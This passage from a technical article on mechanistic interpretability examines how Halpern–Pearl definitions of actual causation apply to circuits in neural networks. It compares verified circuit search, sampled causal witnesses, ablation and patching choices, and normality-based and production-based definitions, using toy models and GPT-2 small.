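*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* searches among the internal components of four small image-recognition networks. The components are neurons in one network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the other three. A circuit passes if its output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's output. A *blocking set* is a set of components whose removal leaves no circuit that passes.

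If adding components never makes a passing circuit fail, every passing circuit shares at least one component with every blocking set. In an AND gate, the only passing circuit is {A, B}, and the smallest blocking sets are {A} and {B}. In an OR gate, {A} and {B} each pass, and the smallest blocking set is {A, B}. Passing circuits and blocking sets are related in the same way as minimal cut sets and causes in the lock example. In a monotone model where passing means that φ is true, the minimal blocking sets are exactly the causes under the modified definition.

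The algorithm searches for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes the network fail. It tests single components first, then pairs, then triples. It then computes the smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far. If this set qualifies as a circuit, no smaller circuit exists. Otherwise, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any circuit, and the search continues with larger blocking sets. The experiments stopped at blocking sets of three components, which was sometimes enough to find a smallest circuit.

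Minimality is harder to establish if adding components can break a circuit. In one of the paper's examples, three components have the values v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁ and v₃ = x₁. The output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and it should equal x₂. All three give the right output because v₂ and v₃ cancel out. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it looks minimal, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which gives the right output by itself. AC3 requires checking every smaller subset for the same reason.

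*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* doesn't require the networks to be monotone, because it strengthens the test that a circuit must pass. Verification software proves that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input in a continuous region, and for every value that the components outside the circuit could take on such inputs, including mixtures from different inputs. Adding a component to the circuit then can't break it, because the proof already covers every value the component could have. The updated definition's sufficiency clause similarly requires φ to remain true under many mixtures of values, but it holds the cause at its clean value, whereas the components of a circuit recompute their values.

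Such proofs are slow to compute. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, finding a circuit that provably worked throughout a region of inputs took about 2,971 seconds on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for a search that tested only sampled inputs. The proven circuits were slightly larger, with 19.2 components on average instead of 16.5. But only 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling worked throughout the region, and on the other three datasets the figure was between 9.5% and 27.6%. Current verification software can't handle the largest models. A blocking set found this way also concerns a whole region of inputs, so it isn't necessarily a cause of the output on any particular input.

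### Sampling witnesses

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces exhaustive search with random sampling. Its method, probabilistic causal impact, randomly draws sets of candidate causes, alternative values, and sets of variables to freeze at their actual values. It then averages how far each draw shows the candidate to be necessary and sufficient for the outcome. Under the modified definition, a single frozen set can establish dependence, whereas this score measures how much of the chosen distribution reveals it.

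The main example is a bank that checks only men's credit and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender wouldn't get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her for it. But if the variable "failed a credit check" is frozen at its actual value of "no", changing her gender does get her the loan. Freezing variables never makes her credit a cause. When the bank's decisions are partly random, the method ranks gender above credit, but it ranks credit first if no variables are frozen.

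Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate has a positive score exactly when it is an actual cause. In their scaling test, exact enumeration timed out at 17 variables. Sampling reached somewhere between 73 and 145 variables within an hour, and identified the right cause 85% of the time in models with up to 89 variables.

The main risk is missing a rare witness. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, there are about 16.8 million sets of later heads to freeze. If only one of them revealed dependence, 10,000 uniform random draws would have about a 0.06% chance of including it. Searching small sets was enough in the scaling test because adding frozen variables to a working witness never spoiled it. That isn't guaranteed in networks, where freezing another component can also hide an effect, as in the earlier amplifier example.

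The method needs a causal model that can simulate interventions, which a neural network's forward pass already provides. Urbaniak and colleagues applied it to models of epidemics and house prices, among others, but not to circuits inside a language model.

### A planned test for language-model circuits

Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* proposes a test for circuits that would determine which components were actual causes of the output on each prompt, then report how often each component was an actual cause. The planned first run covers 40 prompts of the Mary-and-John task. In May 2026, the page still listed the test's script as "a stub awaiting implementation".

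Mechanistic Validity suggests searching for witnesses greedily, by ablating everything except the candidate and then restoring components one by one until the output depends on the candidate. The proposal cites the updated Halpern–Pearl definition and lets a witness hold other components at any values, but its version of AC2 lacks a sufficiency condition, which would need to be added before anyone implemented it.

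This method can accept Billy's throw as a cause in the rock-throwing model. The search can start with Suzy's throw, Suzy's hit and Billy's hit all set to 0, and then let Billy's hit follow its equation again. The bottle now shatters if Billy throws and stays whole if he doesn't, so the search stops and reports his throw as a cause. This witness would fail the sufficiency clause.

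## Which modelling choices can change the verdict?

Before searching for witnesses, a researcher has to choose a causal model, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions leave much of that choice open. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the equations are objective once someone has chosen the variables, because the world determines what each intervention does. The choice of variables and their possible values is partly subjective, so judgments of actual causation are too. In a neural network, the weights determine the equations, but two researchers who define φ or the components differently can still disagree about what caused an answer.

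### Where the threshold lies

In Halpern's river example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, another dumps 60, and the fish die. The lethal threshold is 80 kilograms, but Halpern also considers thresholds of 120 and 50. To compare the definitions with patching, we can treat each company as a component with a corrupted value of 0 and let φ be "the fish die". The numbers in brackets are the kilograms in the river after the patch.

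| Threshold | Company | Noising removes φ? | Denoising restores φ? | Original and updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | larger | yes (60) | no (100) | cause | cause |
| 120 | smaller | yes (100) | no (60) | cause | cause |
| 80 | larger | yes (60) | yes (100) | cause | cause |
| 80 | smaller | no (100) | no (60) | depends on permitted values | no |
| 50 | larger | no (60) | yes (100) | cause | part of a cause |
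| 50 | smaller | no (100) | yes (60) | cause | part of a cause |

As with the ADDER gate, the type depends on the threshold. The pair behaves like an AND gate at a threshold of 120 and like an OR gate at 50.

A network's answer has a natural threshold at a logit difference of 0, above which the right name wins. Suppose the logit difference is A + B + R, where A is 1.0, B is 0.6 and R is the contribution of everything else, which varies between prompts. If R is −1.2, the right answer needs both A and B. If R is −0.8, it needs only A, and if R is −0.5, either one is enough. The same two components can therefore form an AND gate on one prompt and an OR gate on another, even if their own contributions never change.

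A researcher also has to decide how much detail φ should include. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a server that receives a file from Alice and then one from Bob. It may keep the first file, keep the last file, or merge the two. If the outcome records whose content the server holds, the cause is Alice's request under the first policy, Bob's under the second, and each request under the third. If the outcome records only whether the server holds any content, all three policies become the same OR gate.

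If φ describes the outcome in too much detail, almost everything counts as a cause. If φ were "the river contains exactly 160 kilograms", both companies would be but-for causes whatever the lethal dose. Lee and Bareinboim reply that a "why" question usually implies a contrast, such as a bottle shattering rather than staying whole, and that the outcome variable should distinguish only what the question distinguishes. For the question "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?", φ should therefore specify which name has the higher logit, not the exact logits.

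### Which values a component may take

At a threshold of 80, the smaller company is a cause under the original and updated definitions only if the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, which Halpern gives as 21 to 79 kilograms.

Patching between two runs can set the larger company's pollution only to 0 or 100. At 0 the fish live whether or not the smaller company pollutes, and at 100 they die either way, so no combination of patches from this prompt pair can show that the smaller company matters. Mean ablation can show this if, for example, half the prompts are clean and half are corrupted, which makes the larger company's mean 50. With the larger company held at 50, the total is 110 if the smaller company pollutes and the fish die, and 50 if it doesn't and they live, which completes the witness.

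The result depends on which prompts go into the mean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) both average over corrupted inputs. In the river example, that mean would be 0, so there would no longer be a witness. Zero ablation gives the same value here only because the corrupted value happens to be 0.

The modified definition avoids part of this problem, because it freezes components only at actual values. But it still lets the candidate cause take any possible alternative value. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who obey the highest-ranking officer. A major and a sergeant both order them to march, and they march. If each officer can only order a march or stay silent, the model is an OR gate, and each order is part of a cause under the modified definition. Halpern and Hitchcock add a third value, "some other order", because without it the model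 can't express that the major outranks the sergeant. The modified definition's verdicts then change:

- If the major gives a different order, the soldiers don't march. The major's order is a but-for cause.
- If the major stays silent, the soldiers march because the sergeant told them to.
- Whatever the sergeant does, the soldiers follow the major. The sergeant's order is no longer even part of a cause.

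Silence from the major resembles zero ablation, and a different order from him resembles a value taken from a prompt with a different answer. Noising the major's order with a different one reveals a cause that noising it with silence does not.

Extra values can also produce strange causes. Halpern reports a case from Livengood in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate who received no votes to the model. Suppose eight of the winner's voters had chosen the third candidate. The winner would then lead the third candidate by 9 to 8, and if one of the loser's voters also switched to the third candidate, the result would be a tie. By the same reasoning, a component that supports one wrong token could count as a cause of the right answer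 because it might have supported another wrong token instead.

One way to limit such results is to permit only values that some prompt produces. If the larger company always dumps either 0 or 100 kilograms, then 50 is excluded because it is only their average. This restriction also counts against zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours means and values from other prompts, because they remove information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant.

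The choice of replacement value has changed experimental conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits work better on the band of inputs used to extract them. With values from corrupted prompts, the circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it vanished. Zeroing 71–95% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in models with at least 410 million parameters, whereas mean ablation left it between 14% and 68% across the models.

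### Which variables the model contains

In the disjunctive forest fire, the lightning and the match are each only part of a cause under the modified definition. Halpern shows that each is a cause on its own if the model records how the fire started. This model replaces the direct links to the fire with three variables, "lightning only", "match only" and "both", and the forest burns if any of them is 1.

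| Variable | Actual value | Lightning removed | Lightning removed, "match only" frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lightning only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a valid witness under the modified definition, because it keeps "match only" at its actual value. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and by the same argument so is the match. "Match only" plays the same role as Billy's hit, because it changes value when the lightning is removed.

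If the model includes "match only" but neither of the other two mechanism variables, the fire depends on the lightning and "match only". All three definitions then count only the lightning as a cause, and the match is not part of any cause. If the model includes "lightning only" instead, the match is the only cause and the lightning is not part of any. Under the modified definition, the same match can thus be part of a cause, a cause, or neither, although the forest burns under the same conditions in all these models.

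Halpern regards this as a strength, because adding a mechanism variable shows that the modeller cares how the fire came about. Critics may reply that this lets modellers choose their verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether the verdict stabilises as the modeller adds variables. According to Lee and Bareinboim, Halpern later proved that the verdict can alternate forever unless assumptions about normality restrict the witnesses.

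A neural network limits which mechanism variables a researcher can use, because each one has to correspond to something the network computes. If the output depends directly on A and B, a researcher can still define a variable for "B without A", but freezing it has no effect unless the output also depends on that variable. A neuron that is active only when B is present and A is absent would qualify if its activity affects the output.

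Researchers have more freedom when they split a head into features, such as separate directions in its output. If the head is a but-for cause, its features together pass the same test, so some feature or set of features is a cause. If the answer depends on two features, each is a cause when both are needed, but only part of a cause under the modified definition when either is enough, even though the whole head is a but-for cause.

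Splitting one head can also change the verdict on another. In an invented example, head X is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later head Y writes two features, Y₁ = X and Y₂ = −X, and the logit difference is 1 + Y₁ + Y₂.

- If Y is a single variable, the logit difference is 1 whether the researcher noises X, freezes Y or does both. X is not a cause.
- If Y₁ and Y₂ are separate variables, the researcher can noise X and freeze only Y₂ at −2. The logit difference is then 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so X is a cause under all three definitions.

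Under the modified definition, splitting *other* components can make X a cause but can never stop it from being one, because freezing all of a head's features is the same as freezing the head. In the example, however, the features always cancel, so X has no influence on the output through Y. Grant and colleagues make a related point about changes that a later layer ignores. Such a change alters the individual terms that sum to the layer's output but not the output itself, so it can mislead a researcher who studies those terms.

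The split therefore needs a justification that doesn't come from the verdict, such as prompts on which the two features vary separately. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the values of different variables must not be logically related. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" can't be separate variables, because the second can't be true while the first is false. For the same reason, a model shouldn't include both a head's full output and one feature of that output as separate variables.

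### Combinations that neither run contains

Even with suitable variables, clean freezing can put a network into a state that occurs in neither run. Halpern discusses a railway example by Ned Hall. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Hall's model has a variable for each track:

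| Run | Switch flipped | Right track used | Left track used | Train arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch not flipped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch not flipped, left track frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Freezing the left track at its actual value of 0 makes the flip a cause of the arrival under all three definitions. Few people would accept this verdict, since the flip only determined the route. In the last row, the switch points left but the train takes neither track.

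The verdict again depends on the variables. If a single variable records which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause under any definition. If the variables instead record whether each track is blocked, the flip is a cause under the original and updated definitions, since a witness can include a blocked left track. It is not a cause under the modified definition, because neither track is actually blocked.

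A backup head can have the same structure as Hall's unused track. Let X be the main head, let the backup K be 1 exactly when X is 0, and let the answer be right if either is 1. Noising X turns K on, so the answer stays right. If K is also frozen at its clean value of 0, the answer becomes wrong. Lee and Bareinboim call this pair of equations a *reduced switch* and treat the "backup" as a relay that opposes the switch. The modified definition counts X as a cause whether K is described as a backup or a relay.

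In Suzy and Billy's model, Billy's hit also depends on his throw, which Suzy doesn't control, and the reduced switch has no equivalent variable. If a researcher treats that throw as fixed background, Billy's hit is just the opposite of Suzy's. So whether the main head resembles a preempting cause or a railway switch can depend on whether the model includes what drives the backup.

**Normality.** Halpern and Hitchcock's remedy is to rank possible states by how normal they are. A witness counts only if the changed cause and the frozen values occur together in some state at least as normal as the actual one. The railway witness fails, because a train that ignores the switch is less normal than one that follows it. Suzy's witness passes, because in an ordinary state where nobody throws, Suzy doesn't throw and Billy doesn't hit. A stricter rule would apply the test to the complete state that the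 intervention produces. Suzy's witness could then fail too, because in that state Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses.

The first rule suggests a check for networks. After noising X with W frozen, a researcher can look for a natural prompt on which X is close to x_corr and W is close to w_clean. If W has the same value in both original runs, the corrupted prompt meets this condition. It is unlikely to do so when W is the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, because they already support the right name in the clean run.

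Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that normality gives modellers more freedom, since the right ranking can block any causal claim. They point to psychological research on what people treat as normal, including statistical frequency, moral rules, institutional policies and proper functioning. Frequency is the easiest to apply to a network, because researchers can measure it over a stated set of prompts. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) also uses normality to make causation a matter of degree, so an unusual witness can support a weaker claim rather than none.

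Ranking witnesses by normality doesn't solve every version of the railway case. If both tracks are actually blocked, the original and updated definitions count the flip as a cause of the train *not* arriving, using a witness in which the left track is clear. Halpern credits Schumacher with pointing out that this witness is more normal than the actual situation, so the ranking can't exclude it. The modified definition excludes the witness because the left track is actually blocked.

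**Production.** Lee and Bareinboim propose a definition that uses only the structural equations. It has three requirements for a cause X:

1. *Dependence.* Changing X removes the outcome while some set of other variables holds chosen values. These values need not be actual ones, but the variables must be ones that keep their values when X alone changes. No smaller set taken from X and these variables may be able to remove the outcome.
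2. *Production.* A path leads from X to the outcome, and every variable along the way changes and is itself a cause.
3. *Asymmetry.* The alternative value of X must not meet the first two requirements in the model where X takes that value.

The railway switch fails the first requirement. Both track variables depend on the switch, so neither may be frozen, and the train arrives whichever way the switch is set. Suzy's throw meets the requirement because Billy's throw doesn't depend on hers. With Billy's throw set to 0, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, and her hit is an intermediate cause.

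This definition rules out clean freezing as evidence whenever the frozen component would have responded. To show that a main head is a cause despite its backup, a researcher would have to disable the backup through something the main head doesn't affect. Suzy's witness meets this condition, and it matches the run that denoises her throw while Billy's throw stays at 0. In the earlier example where K cancels X, the modified definition counts X as a cause but Lee and Bareinboim's does not, because K responds to X.

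Lee and Bareinboim accept that any definition that rejects switches must also reject preemption in a model too coarse to tell the two apart. They classify one kind of preemption as a switch, in which Billy decides not to throw because he sees Suzy throw. Philosophers still disagree about that case. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticises Andreas and Günther, who first treated the distinction between switches and preemption as structural and later attributed it to deviancy, a change that reversed some of their earlier verdicts.

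The definition would also be hard to apply to a transformer. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm is fast when each variable has few inputs and paths are short. On random models with 20 variables and at most three inputs each, its median time was under a second, but a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can read from 132 earlier heads.

### How far patching leaves the normal range

Patched networks often enter states that they wouldn't reach on their own. Besides their proof about copying individual coordinates, Grant and colleagues tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations from learned features, and exchanging learned directions between runs. With each method, the resulting activations were further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another. They stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate a result. If no later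 computation uses a change, it doesn't undermine a claim about the output, though it may undermine one about an intermediate layer.

Some effects of a patch appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues built a toy network in which a patch activates a normally silent unit, then added a context value v and a third class, C. The patched network outputs class A, as intended, when v is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it outputs C, although C normally requires v to be at least 1. A researcher who tested the patch only at values of v below 0.75 would miss this change.

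The verdict can also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda measured the name movers in GPT-2 small, which normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When Gaussian noise corrupted the repeated name, the name movers split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When another name replaced it, they kept their usual pattern with the names' roles exchanged. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that steer the name movers, and the normalised recovery was 1.04 with the replaced name but only 0.49 with noise. The same clean values can look sufficient or insufficient depending on whether the corrupted run still works normally.

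Nadaf's library includes an automatic check. It records each component's mean and spread on ordinary inputs, then measures the distance of a patched value with

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the patched value, μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The library flags values with D above 2. It classifies a flagged value as harmless if the patch changes the output by less than 10% of the original difference, and as "pernicious" otherwise.

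This check would miss the problem in the railway example, where "switch not flipped" and "left track unused" are each ordinary but impossible together. Clean freezing creates the same kind of state, because x_corr and w_clean each come from a real run. Detecting such a state requires the *joint* distribution of the components. The default threshold is also too strict for long vectors if the library uses the formula without rescaling. For a Gaussian vector of 768 numbers, natural values typically have a D of about 28.

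The modified definition's verdict still holds when it depends on an unnatural state, because the structural equations cover every permitted value and the network does produce the measured output. But the verdict then relies on how the network behaves in a state it may never enter without intervention.

### What an average can hide

Results for single prompts raise one more choice, which is how to combine them. An average patching score of 0.5, as Mechanistic Validity points out, may mean a moderate effect on every prompt or a decisive one on half of them. For a true-or-false φ, even a steady score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the result depends on how far the two original runs lie from the threshold:

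| Clean and corrupted logit differences | Recovery on each prompt | Denoised logit difference | Prompts on which φ returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 0.5 on all | 1 | all |
| 2 and −4 | 0.5 on all | −1 | none |
| Either pair | 1 on half, 0 on half | clean value on half, corrupted value on half | half |

All three cases have a mean recovery of 0.5. Denoising restores φ on a prompt when the recovery on that prompt exceeds −LD_corr / (LD_clean − LD_corr). This threshold is 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

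*Certified Interventional Fidelity* clips each recovery score to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging, which hides further differences. Suppose a head has a recovery of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, where it pushes the network further from the right answer. Its mean recovery is 0 without clipping and 0.5 with it.

The average also depends on which interventions a study samples. In one experiment, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compared an image classifier with a compressed version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped units' values between images. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

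A mean recovery close to 0 or 1 is more informative about individual prompts than one in the middle. Restoring the three name movers in GPT-2 small gave a mean clipped recovery of 0.964. Since no clipped score can exceed 1, at most 7.2% of the sampled prompts can have had a recovery of 0.5 or less. A mean of 0.5 would set no such limit, because every prompt could have scored exactly 0.5.
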